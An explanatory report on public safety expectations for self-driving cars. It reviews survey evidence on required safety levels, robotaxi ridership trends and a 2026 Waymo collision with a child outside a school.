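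In both studies, people who rated themselves above a given safety level were less willing to accept a car or driver at that level. The table shows the strength of this link as odds ratios, calculated from the researchers' regression results. The odds are the chance of accepting divided by the chance of refusing. A ratio of 0.23 means that the odds of accepting were 0.23 times as high for people who rated themselves above the level as for other people, and a ratio of 1 would mean no link.

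| Safety level | Self-driving car, study 1 | Human driver, study 1 | Self-driving car, study 2 | Human driver, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 75 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 90 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.14 |

In the first study, people's ratings of their own driving predicted what they demanded of self-driving cars about as well as what they demanded of human drivers. In the second, the link was much weaker for self-driving cars. People seem to have judged human taxi drivers largely against themselves, but self-driving cars partly by some other standard.

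Some of the link between drivers' self-ratings and the safety they require may also come from how people use sliders. Someone who tends to choose high numbers will give high answers to both questions, even if neither opinion influences the other.

Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found a similar pattern in an online sample of American drivers. Most wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they believed they were before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one, or allow them on public roads. The answer about public roads is hardest to explain with the decision rule, because allowing the cars there does not require anyone to stop driving. Drivers who think they are excellent could still want a merely good self-driving car to replace a drunk driver.

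### Percentages and percentiles

The first study's slider started at 0, meaning no improvement on the average driver, so nobody could say they were worse than average. This alone would have inflated drivers' average rating of themselves. Nine of the ten imaginary drivers could honestly answer that half of all crashes would disappear if everyone drove like them. The tenth, whose driving would make crashes five and a half times as common, could answer no lower than 0. Their answers would average a 45% reduction in crashes, although the ten drivers are by definition average as a group.

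The question about everybody driving like the respondent also measures the wrong risk for deciding whether to switch to a self-driving car. Someone who has never caused a crash could reasonably answer 100%, but other people would still run into them, so their own risk of being in a crash is well above zero. A self-driving car might lower that risk even for a faultless driver.

Shariff and colleagues suspected that many people in the first study had misread percentages as percentiles. A car that is "10% safer than average" has 10% fewer crashes than the average driver, but a car at the 10th percentile is safer than only a tenth of drivers, so most people would be sensible to refuse it. If many respondents confused the two, they were less demanding than they seemed when only 11% said they would accept a car 10% safer than average.

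The researchers switched to percentiles in the second study partly for this reason, but the new instructions could cause the same confusion. They used a percentage to explain safety, telling people that a car 50% safer than the average human would cut a person's lifetime chance of dying in a crash from 1 in 600 to 1 in 1,200. They then asked people to choose a percentile, meaning the share of drivers that the car must beat. They also referred to buying a self-driving car in the instructions but to riding in one on the answer scale.

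No fixed formula converts one measure into the other. The car offered to the ten imaginary drivers was 25% safer than average but safer than only one driver in ten. A respondent who wants a car to be safer than 79% of drivers is therefore not asking for 79% fewer crashes. These problems make it unwise to use any one of the numbers as an engineering target, but they don't cast much doubt on the better-than-average effect, which Koppel and colleagues found on three different scales.

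### Teaching drivers about the bias

The first two studies showed that self-ratings and safety demands are correlated, but not that one causes the other. In May 2018 Shariff and colleagues tested for causation by trying to change people's self-ratings. They recruited 1,925 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About half read an explanation of the better-than-average effect, with examples from physical attractiveness, teaching and driving, and the rest did not. Everyone then rated their own safety as a percentile and said how safe either a self-driving car or a human driver would have to be for them to accept a ride.

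The explanation lowered self-ratings, as intended. They averaged 60.6 among people who had read it and 72.5 among those who had not. It also clearly lowered the standard people set for human drivers, but had no statistically significant effect on the standard they set for self-driving cars.

A real effect can fail to reach statistical significance, so the size of the effect matters. The published test results imply that the explanation lowered what people demanded of human drivers by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers varied), but lowered what they demanded of self-driving cars by less than a tenth of one. Even the top of the 95% confidence interval for cars, about 0.2 standard deviations, is less than half the effect for human drivers.

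Taking 12 points off drivers' average self-rating did not noticeably lower the safety they asked of the car, which counts against the theory that people demand very safe cars because they overrate themselves. The link between self-ratings and demanded safety in the earlier studies may instead come from a third factor, such as general caution. A cautious person may drive carefully, rate their own driving highly and want every vehicle they ride in to be very safe. Persuading them that they drive slightly worse than they thought would not make them less cautious.

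The experiment does not rule out the theory. Reading a short explanation is a weak treatment, and some participants may have lowered their self-ratings without changing their minds. On average, they still rated themselves above the median. But the explanation did change how safe they wanted human drivers to be, so it was strong enough to affect at least one safety demand. A stronger test would show drivers a measured record of their own braking, speeding and phone use, then ask how safe they want a self-driving car to be.

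Agarwal, De Freitas and colleagues (2024) found more support for the role of self-ratings. In a representative sample of 580 Americans, people preferred less automation in their own cars than in other people's. The researchers traced this difference to how people compared drivers with automated vehicles: they rated themselves more favorably on safety and trustworthiness than they rated others. That fits the decision rule, since somebody who thinks other drivers are dangerous should want those drivers to switch to automated cars. But the analysis relied on opinions people already held, so general caution or some other trait could again explain part of the link.

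### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to rely on a machine that performs at least as well as a person. It may also explain why people demand that self-driving cars be very safe, and this explanation doesn't depend on how people rate their own driving. Psychologists demonstrated the aversion in tasks such as predicting students' performance and making medical diagnoses before anyone applied the idea to driving.

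In the third experiment by Shariff and colleagues, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79.1% of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 67.9%. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two questions, so the 11-point gap is unlikely to be due to differences in how well the two groups thought they drove.

The standard for human drivers was also higher than passengers can usually count on. About two-thirds of drivers fall below the 68th percentile, and taxi passengers rarely know whether their driver is one of them. The 67.9 figure may therefore reflect the driver people would like more than the minimum they would accept.

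In the second study, 19 people said they would ride in a self-driving car even if it were among the least safe 1% of drivers, while only one would ride with a human driver that unsafe. The researchers guessed that the 19 were enthusiasts who wanted to try the technology regardless of its safety record.

Evidence from people who don't drive helps separate algorithm aversion from overconfidence in one's own driving. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese university students to imagine taking a taxi. Some read that its human driver was as safe as the average human driver, and others read that it was a self-driving car with that same level of safety. The students found the risk of the self-driving car less acceptable, although 207 of them had no driving experience and so had little driving ability to overrate.

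Most British non-drivers also think somebody in a self-driving vehicle should be able to take over. *Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 4,860 people in late 2021, in which 79% of non-drivers and 81% of drivers held this view. If people wanted this mainly because they trusted their own driving, the two groups should have differed more.

Reluctance to trust a self-driving car can be rational even without any prejudice against machines, because the company's safety claim may be wrong. Suppose a company advertises a car as 50% safer than the average driver, but a customer thinks there is a one in five chance that the car is twice as dangerous as average. If the average driver's risk is 100, the customer should expect the car's risk to be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 80. The customer should therefore consider the car only 20% safer than average, and should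 refuse it if they believe they are 30% safer than average themselves.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that this kind of distrust matters a great deal. Lower trust in the self-driving car's performance explained why participants found its risk less acceptable, while fear and dread did not. In a further experiment, lower trust and stronger negative feelings both helped explain why people were less willing to ride. In the decision rule, people seem to raise *c* because they doubt the safety figure and lower *m* because they find the idea of riding unpleasant. Better evidence could reduce their doubt but might do little to make the idea of riding more pleasant.

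Many surveys don't specify how safe the car is, so their results can't be used to make this distinction. In a British poll by Opinium, 71% of adults preferred a taxi with a human driver and 8% preferred a driverless one, but some of the 71% may believe that driverless taxis crash more.

### Four to five times as safe

*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) concluded that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which is the most widely quoted figure for the safety people require. The study did not ask any of its 499 participants in the Chinese city of Tianjin to compare the two. About half judged the risks of human-driven vehicles, and the others judged the same risks for self-driving vehicles.

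Each person saw a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and marked each as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". For each kind of vehicle, the researchers counted the share of people who chose one of the last two answers and fitted a curve showing how that share fell as the risk rose. They used the curves to find the risk that a given share of participants, such as half, would accept from each kind of vehicle. They then divided the risk for human-driven vehicles by the risk for self-driving ones to get the required safety ratio.

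This method avoids several problems with the American sliders. Participants didn't have to understand percentiles or rate their own driving, and those who judged one kind of vehicle never saw the questions about the other. But they were a convenience sample, and Liu said in the interview *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?* that results from a single survey were "not conclusive".

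Liu and colleagues later repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and analysed less serious harms as well. The table shows how many times as safe self-driving vehicles would have to be, averaged over acceptance rates from 30% to 80%:

| Harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

The results for deaths are more convincing because they are similar in two countries with very different incomes. A car four to five times as safe would have 75% to 80% fewer deaths. If the same reduction applied to all crashes, the car would be safer than even the drivers with children in the back. Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes would meet the standard for injuries in both countries, but its record on deaths is still too short to show whether it meets the standard for deaths.

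The ratio is more believable than the risk levels participants said they would accept. If people acted on those answers, they would refuse to travel by ordinary car. Half of the South Korean participants would accept no more than one death a year per 100,000 people from human-driven vehicles, but the country's actual rate was more than eight times as high. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times what half of the participants said they would accept.

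Measured against the real death rate, self-driving vehicles would have to be 38 times as safe to satisfy half of the South Korean participants and 376 times as safe to satisfy half of the Chinese participants. A press summary, *Self-driving cars must reduce traffic fatalities by at least 75 percent* (2018), says the researchers proposed two standards because of this gap. They called a car four to five times as safe as human drivers "tolerable" and one about a hundred times as safe as current traffic, similar to rail or commercial aviation, "broadly acceptable".

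The ratio of four to five is useful only if people understate the risk they would accept by about the same factor for both kinds of vehicle. That is plausible but untested. People have lived with the danger of ordinary cars all their lives, but few participants could have had similar experience with self-driving ones.

### Safer than the safest human

Tennant and colleagues asked British respondents how safe self-driving vehicles should be, and 61% chose either "much safer than the safest human driver" or "never causing a serious collision". Only 18% chose "as safe as the average human driver" or said that it didn't matter. This seems to strongly support the claim that self-driving cars must beat the best drivers.

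But the question was about how safe the vehicles *should* be, and people can want a very high standard and still be willing to ride in a car that falls short of it. Respondents with the most positive views of the technology were more likely than others to set a high standard. Of the 861 who set a low one, 76% were uncomfortable with the idea of riding in a self-driving vehicle, compared with 58% of all respondents. One of them called the vehicles "Accidents waiting to happen." People who never intend to ride in a self-driving car may not care much what standard it meets, while enthusiasts may ask for near-perfection because they think it is achievable.

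A later British survey asked more directly about use. In Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, the consultancy DG Cities reports what a representative sample of 1,000 people said in December 2024 about cars at four levels of safety:

| Safety compared with a competent and careful driver | Willing to use the car |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
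| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

More than half of respondents would use a car that was only slightly safer than a competent and careful driver, which is a much lower bar than the safest human. The jump from 3.7% to 36.8% also shows that people care a great deal about whether the car is less safe than a careful driver. About a quarter would not use even a much safer car, probably because they distrust or dislike self-driving cars or don't need one. However, "competent and careful" is vague, and respondents who think it describes them may have compared the car with their own driving.

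People ask for even smaller safety gains when the question is about policy. In a second DG Cities survey, in February 2025, support for widespread introduction of self-driving cars almost doubled if the cars would cut deaths and serious injuries by 10% rather than leave them unchanged. TransportXtra's *Public has safety concerns over advanced driver assistance systems* reports that in DG Cities research the prospect of a 5% cut raised support from under half of respondents to nearly three-quarters.

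These answers can be consistent with the American finding that only 11% would ride in a car 10% safer than average, because a driver can apply the same decision rule to both questions and reach different answers. A 10% fall in national casualties benefits everyone on the road, and a careful driver can support it without giving up driving. But the same driver may believe that riding in a car 10% safer than average would be less safe than driving themselves.

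### Opinions of other drivers

People also underestimate how dangerous human driving is. When DG Cities asked how many people were killed or seriously injured on British roads in 2023, 92% of respondents guessed too low. Their average guess was 11,402, compared with an official figure of 29,711. Suraci argues that correcting this mistake could increase support for self-driving cars, because people who think the roads are fairly safe see little to gain from changing them.

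*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (Rafe and Das, 2026) uses a 2024 Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of Americans said people in their area were driving less safely than five years earlier. Respondents who worried more about speeding, drunk driving and phone use by drivers in their area rated AI's driving, relative to humans', slightly higher than other respondents did. But they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which went with a lower opinion of its driving, and the two effects almost cancelled out.

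The survey measured worry only once, so it can't show what a publicity campaign would do. Still, it suggests that reminding people about drunk and distracted drivers may make them more worried about road safety without making them keener on self-driving cars.

People who don't drive seem to judge human drivers more harshly than drivers do. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, held separately for drivers and non-drivers. Most participants in the driver groups thought that most British drivers were careful and competent, but nobody in the Leicester group of non-drivers thought so.

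Non-drivers in the workshops had a low opinion of human drivers but would not settle for a machine that was only slightly better. One rural non-driver wanted almost perfect driving because the technology was meant to reduce deaths. Others compared self-driving cars to surgeons, from whom they expected more than ordinary human performance. The workshops were too small to represent the country, but they show that people who don't drive, and so can't overrate their own driving, can also demand a very safe car.

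### Answers from people who have never ridden in one

Most of these studies asked people to imagine a car they had never used. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026) surveyed people in 17 countries about cars that drive themselves in some conditions but need a person ready to take over. It warns that experience may substantially change opinions, and recommends giving people standard descriptions or demonstrations before asking what they would accept.

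The safety threshold that people gave in Shariff and colleagues' third experiment may not apply to somebody who now sees robotaxis every day. The researchers ran the experiment about two months after an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, when few Americans could hail a driverless car. In surveys by the American Automobile Association, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle had just risen from 63% to 73% in about six months.

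Shariff and colleagues acknowledged that real consumers might behave quite differently from their respondents. They mentioned anecdotes of passengers who were nervous before their first ride but soon became comfortable, and in some cases began to trust the car too much.

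## Whether people who ask for more safety still ride

Paid driverless rides offer a check on what people tell pollsters. Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 by about March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*; InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*). Waymo (2026) reports 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times the 2024 total.

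Growth seems to have slowed since then. In November Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026) quoted a Bloomberg report that still put the figure at "more than 500,000" a week, even though Claims Journal (2026) had reported in February that Waymo planned to expand testing and launch new services across 20 cities during the year. California publishes more exact figures. Waymo completed a record 1.53 million rides there in September, 50% more than a year earlier, but Hubbard calculates that the weekly rate was only 8% above its April peak.

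Part of the slowdown came from Waymo keeping its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July. Its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September as freeway access returned. The quick recovery suggests that customers had missed the faster routes rather than become afraid of the cars.

In November, California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from freeways after its cars drove into work zones, and the company paused freeway rides in every city (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Any drop in rides this winter will therefore be weak evidence of public fear.

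Demand may also be starting to limit growth. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Waymo's California cars drove 50% more miles with no ride assigned, while rides fell by 3%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, but also that Waymo may have been preparing new areas or recovering from the freeway pause.

### Who rides, and how often

Two national surveys in early 2026 asked Americans whether they had ever ridden in a self-driving car. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 5% said they had, according to Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*. Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*, put the share at 7% in a survey of 8,567 adults. They also found large differences between groups:

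| Group | Have ridden in a self-driving car |
|---|---|
| Men | 10.2% |
| Women | 4.1% |
| Aged 25 to 44 | 12.8% |
| Aged 65 or over | 1.1% |
| Graduate degree | 18.1% |
| Some college or associate degree | 3.1% |
| Highest-income households | 12.6% |
| Lowest-income households | 3.4% |

Some of these differences reflect where the service operates and who already uses ride-hailing, not only who is willing to ride. A retired person in rural Ohio, for example, may never have had access to a robotaxi.

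The surveys also allow a rough estimate of repeat use. The United States has about 270 million adults, so the 5% to 7% who say they have ridden represent about 13 to 19 million people. Waymo, by far the largest American service, had given only a little over 20 million rides by February 2026. Even with two passengers on every ride, that comes to only two or three rides per person. Some customers ride every week, so many others must have ridden just once, or some respondents must have counted something else, such as a Tesla with a human supervising it.

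MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that 5% of Los Angeles County residents had used a robotaxi in the previous year, compared with 28% who had used a service such as Uber or Lyft. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 people in the county between February and May.

### Unease in the polls

Most Americans remain uneasy about riding. In Pew's February survey, 71% said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable in a driverless car, and only 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable. In 2018, the American Automobile Association found that 73% were too afraid to ride. People can be uncomfortable without being too afraid to ride, so opinion may have improved a little. Broderick (2026) reported in October, in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, that Americans might be warming to the cars.

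The Los Angeles survey is more troubling for the companies, because Waymo already carries passengers there. Only 9% of residents considered vehicles such as Waymo's safe from crashes, the lowest share for any form of transport in the survey. The researchers could not tell whether residents distrusted the technology or the way other drivers would react to it. Concern about other drivers has some basis, since almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions, usually with the Waymo in front.

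Waymo's reported reductions in crashes have not reassured these residents. But many of them may never have seen the figures, so the survey does not rule out that better evidence would persuade them.

British opinion is slightly more negative. The polling company YouGov put similar questions about driverless taxis to 1,002 American adults and 1,000 British ones:

| Answer | United States | Britain |
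|---|---|---|
| Trust them little or not at all | 74% | 79% |
| Would not be comfortable riding under any circumstances | 53% | 59% |
| Would choose a human driver at the same price and convenience | 78% | 85% |

The last two rows imply that about a quarter of the public in each country prefers a human driver but does not rule out driverless taxis, assuming that everyone who rules them out also prefers a human driver. A shorter wait or a lower fare could persuade some of these people. Weather matters too, since 29% of the Americans said they would be comfortable only when it was good.

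In November 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Most Londoners also feel uncomfortable, but YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that they tend to expect the cars to be as safe as human-driven ones one day. Some of their discomfort may therefore fade as the evidence improves.

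### Sharing the street

People who refuse to ride might still be happy to let others do so. Batur and Pendyala asked about both, and found that the answers hardly differed:

| Situation | Comfortable |
|---|---|
| Riding alone in a self-driving car | 24.7% |
| Driving alongside one | 24.5% |
| Walking or cycling near one | 22.0% |
| Sharing a ride in one with strangers | 16.1% |

A pedestrian who never plans to ride in a robotaxi is not necessarily more relaxed about it than a potential passenger. The low figure for shared rides must be due more to the strangers than to the software, because the car is the same.

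Many Britons seem to want driverless cars banned, as well as being uncomfortable riding in them. In January 2026 YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 adults whether fully driverless cars should be allowed on British roads, and 62% appear to have said no. That is close to the 59% who would never be comfortable riding in a driverless taxi. If people objected only to their own risk as passengers, far fewer should oppose allowing the cars than refuse to ride in them.

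### What a robotaxi replaces

The decision rule described earlier compares the car's risk with the driver's own. A robotaxi passenger should instead compare the car's risk with the risk of whatever the ride replaces, which changes from trip to trip.

The invented rates used earlier were 1 crash per million miles for an attentive driver, 11 for an impaired one and 2 for the average. If a robotaxi's rate were 1.5, someone who drives to work sober and attentive would face a greater risk riding in it. After several drinks on a Friday night, the same person would cut their crash risk by 86% by taking the robotaxi instead of driving, or by 25% by taking it instead of a taxi with an average driver. They could truthfully tell a pollster that the robotaxi drives worse than they do, and still take it home after drinking.

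Buses are generally much safer for their passengers than cars, so a bus passenger who switches to a robotaxi to save 20 minutes may be accepting extra risk even if the robotaxi drives more safely than any human.

A September 2025 survey of more than 1,000 British drivers found that 73% would trust their own judgement more than a self-driving car's systems, while 54% would not use such a car (Huseyin, 2025, *Majority of UK drivers do not trust fully self-driving cars, survey shows*). Even if everyone who refused was among the 73%, that leaves at least 19% of drivers who trusted themselves more but did not treat that as a reason to refuse.

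Robotaxi passengers also avoid riding with a driver they don't know. In the Los Angeles survey, 23% of residents rated driverless vehicles safe or very safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for rides with an Uber or Lyft driver. Among women, the figures were 21% and 13%. A woman travelling alone at night may therefore reasonably choose a robotaxi even if she thinks a human driver is less likely to crash.

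Some passengers want a guarantee that no human driver will turn up. In Austin and Atlanta, people book Waymo's cars through Uber, which may send a human driver instead. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called this "a little bit of a crapshoot" and cited growing demand for a consistent service as a reason the company will end the arrangement in January 2028. Mawakana has a commercial reason to emphasise that demand, but such demand is plausible among people who already ride regularly.

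Price is harder to separate from preference. Someone who pays more for a robotaxi than for a human driver on the same route clearly values something about it, but riders may only want the discount when the robotaxi is cheaper. Fares may also be lower than the service costs to run, and some customers might leave if fares rose to cover the full cost. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, though some of that loss comes from the division's other businesses.

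### Whether growth means that sceptics are riding

A tenfold rise in rides could mean that people have overcome their doubts, or only that Waymo brought its cars to more people who were already willing to ride.

A rough calculation for California suggests that Waymo has not yet needed to win over people who say they would never ride. About 14 million adults live in Los Angeles County and the San Francisco Bay Area. In Pew's national survey, 23% of adults were at least somewhat comfortable with riding, which would be about 3 million people there. Waymo's 357,000 weekly rides in September would be enough to give about one in nine of them a ride each week. The true share could be smaller, because Californians may be keener than other Americans.

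However, some uneasy people do ride. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, about 28% of those who had ridden in a self-driving car did not say they would be comfortable riding alone in one. Some may have been uneasy beforehand but ridden anyway, perhaps because a friend booked the car, while others may have disliked the ride.

Riders do not seem to have low standards either. About three-quarters of all respondents wanted to be able to take manual control if something went wrong, and people who had ridden were as likely to want this as people who had not. Waymo's passengers cannot take over the driving, so many people must be riding without a safeguard they say they want. This is the clearest sign in the polls that people who ask for more safety will sometimes ride without it.

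### Whether riding changes people's minds

People who have ridden in a self-driving car are much more positive about the technology. In Pew's survey, 40% of them were extremely or very comfortable with riding, compared with 5% of other people. Batur and Pendyala found that 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders were comfortable riding alone. They also found that riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable, and to prefer crossing the road ahead of a driverless car rather than one with a person at the wheel.

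But both surveys compared riders with non-riders at one point in time, and people who like the idea are more likely to try it. In Pew's survey, about 2% of adults have ridden and are very comfortable (40% of the 5% who have ridden), and nearly 5% are very comfortable but have never ridden. So about 30% of very comfortable people have ridden, compared with 3% of everyone else. If riding changed nobody's mind, people who were already very comfortable must have been about nine times as likely as others to try it.

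That difference is large but not implausible. People aged 25 to 44 were more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those aged 65 or over, and age influences the decision much less directly than comfort with the idea does. Selection could therefore explain most of the gap, although anecdotes of nervous passengers who relax within minutes suggest the ride itself also has some effect.

An experiment could separate the two. Researchers could give vouchers for a free ride to a random half of a group of people who had never taken one, and later ask everyone how comfortable they were. Suppose, hypothetically, that these were the results:

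| Outcome | Voucher | No voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Took a ride | 40% | 5% |
| Comfortable afterwards | 30% | 23% |

The voucher led an extra 35% of people to ride and made an extra 7% comfortable. If it affected opinion only through the ride, then riding raised comfort by 20 percentage points among the people the voucher persuaded to try it (7 divided by 35). That would be a substantial effect, but much smaller than the 51-point gap between riders and non-riders in Batur and Pendyala's survey. The estimate also would not apply to people who refused to ride even for free, who may be the hardest to reassure.

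Comparing cities with and without robotaxis would show whether seeing the cars every day changes attitudes, even among people who never ride. A single survey cannot do this well, because Waymo did not choose its cities at random. San Francisco, for instance, had many technology workers before it had robotaxis. A better method is to survey two cities before and after the service starts in one of them, then subtract the change in the city without robotaxis from the change in the city with them. If the share of people comfortable with the cars rose from 25% to 35% in the city with robotaxis and from 25% to 30% in the other, the estimated effect would be 5 points. Waymo is expanding to London, so YouGov's survey of Londoners could provide the starting figure there.

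Differences between countries give little support to the idea that exposure alone makes people comfortable. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed 2024 surveys from 29 countries, in which 57% of adults were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Americans were more concerned than average, even though the United States already had one of the world's largest robotaxi services. People in Japan and South Korea were consistently more comfortable, though neither country had a service on that scale. However, the country people lived in explained only about 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes to AI, so national comparisons leave most of the differences between individuals unexplained.

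### Objections that have nothing to do with crashes

Jobs are the most prominent objection unrelated to safety. In the 29-country survey, about six in ten people worried that AI would take over many jobs. The question covered all kinds of work, so it does not show how many people oppose robotaxis for this reason. *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that job losses are what British people fear most about driverless cars.

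The fear has some support in Los Angeles. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) cites data from Gridwise, a company that analyses drivers' earnings, showing that the city's ride-hail drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. The timing alone does not prove Waymo caused the fall, since the number of drivers and the demand for rides also change for other reasons.

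Residents may also object to the cars' cameras filming them in the street, or to cars stopping unexpectedly and blocking the road. Three-quarters of respondents in Batur and Pendyala's survey thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, and people who had ridden in a self-driving car agreed as often as those who had not. A person can enjoy the ride and still want the city to decide how many cars may operate and where they may stop.

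Even if self-driving cars were safer than the best human drivers, all of these objections would still apply. The objection about jobs could grow stronger, because safer robotaxis would attract more passengers and leave less work for human drivers.

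## Why single crashes are judged against a careful driver

In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman predicts that individual crashes will affect public acceptance more than crash rates do. After each serious crash, people will ask whether they would have avoided it themselves. If they think they would have, the company will not persuade them, whatever its overall record.

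A careful driver is a much harder standard to meet than an average one. People who read about a crash compare the car with themselves, and most people rate their own driving above average. They also know how the crash ended, and they don't have to prove they would have avoided it. Someone who reads that a child ran out between two parked cars can easily imagine having slowed down, even if they pass hundreds of parked cars a week without slowing down.

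The company also gets no credit for crashes that never happened. Suppose self-driving cars took over all American driving and cut deaths by 95%. Compared with the 36,640 deaths in 2025, that would save about 34,800 lives a year, but nobody could name any of the people saved. About 1,800 people would still die each year. If a careful driver would have prevented one in twenty of those deaths, newspapers would have a new one to report roughly every four days.

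Software also tends to fail differently from people. If a self-driving car avoided 98 of every 100 crashes that human drivers have, but added three that no sober person would cause, it would have five crashes instead of 100. Three of those five would look inexcusable.

In an extreme thought experiment, Koopman imagines annual deaths falling from 40,000 to 40, but all 40 are horrific and no human driver would have caused them. Koopman thinks this is unlikely and concedes that the benefits might still justify the cars. Koopman and Widen (2024) give two other examples in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. In one, total deaths halve, but every victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. In the other, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but all the remaining ones happen because a self-driving car rolled through a stop sign. Both cases could have a positive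 risk balance. People would probably still object to the first because of who gets hurt, and to the second because the car broke a rule that every learner driver knows.

Judging crashes one at a time can also make a dangerous car look blameless. If a car often brakes sharply for no reason, other vehicles will keep hitting it from behind, and the driver behind may look responsible each time. The crash rate would reveal the problem sooner than any single crash would.

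Koopman partly blames the industry for inviting this test by advertising its cars as "safer than a human driver". The public may become more forgiving if the cars prove to be 10 or 100 times safer than human drivers, measured by deaths, but their driving record is still too short to show that.

### The Santa Monica crash

The most detailed public account of the Santa Monica crash is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school, turned left and drove north with nobody inside. The weather was clear and the road dry. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane.

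A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She had come from its left, so she had almost crossed its path. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. A Waymo employee or contractor assisting the car remotely from Michigan called 911.

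NHTSA (2026) described the scene slightly differently when it opened its own investigation five days after the crash. It said the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB's description of a queue is probably more accurate because the NTSB drew on video from the school and the car. In both descriptions, a driver could see that parents were dropping off children.

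At 17 mph, the Waymo was well below the 25 mph speed limit where the crash happened. But it had left a 15 mph school zone only about 40 feet earlier, a distance it would cover in less than two seconds at that speed. The NTSB's preliminary account does not establish whether the car was keeping its speed low because of the children or speeding up after leaving the school zone.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car slowed to under 6 mph before contact, and that a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) also lists 6 mph, but it is a copy of Waymo's own report to the regulator. The 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's model of an attentive driver, which takes the approach speed as given.

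*Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, by Koopman, argues that this leaves out the most important part of careful driving. A child emerging from among stopped cars is a routine hazard at school dropoff, and a careful driver would have slowed down before any child appeared or avoided the street. Koopman makes the same argument about a crash six days earlier, in which a Zoox robotaxi hit a car door that a driver had just opened. Zoox called the contact unavoidable, but a careful driver who had noticed somebody in a newly parked car might have left more room.

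Koopman also told Axios that young drivers react faster than older ones but have much worse safety records. This suggests that judgement can matter more than reflexes, although young drivers also take more deliberate risks.

### How slow would have been slow enough

Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how slowly the car needed to be going to stop in time. At a constant rate of braking, the distance needed to slow from speed *v* to speed *u* is proportional to *v*² − *u*². Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph therefore takes the same distance as stopping from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph. If the Waymo had approached at 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, it would have stopped before reaching the girl.

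This assumes that she would have appeared the same distance ahead of the car and that its software would have reacted just as quickly. Estimating the same thing for a person requires a reaction time and a rate of braking. The table uses 0.75 seconds and 7.6 m/s², the values in the earlier stopping-distance example, and takes Waymo's two impact speeds as correct:

| Approach speed | Waymo's software hits the child at | An attentive human hits the child at |
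|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 22 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 9 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

The second row matches Waymo's claim, with both drivers approaching at 17 mph and the software reacting about 0.3 seconds sooner. The last row matches Koopman's careful driver, who would have needed to go only about 4 mph slower than the Waymo did, which is reasonable to expect outside a school at 8:30 in the morning.

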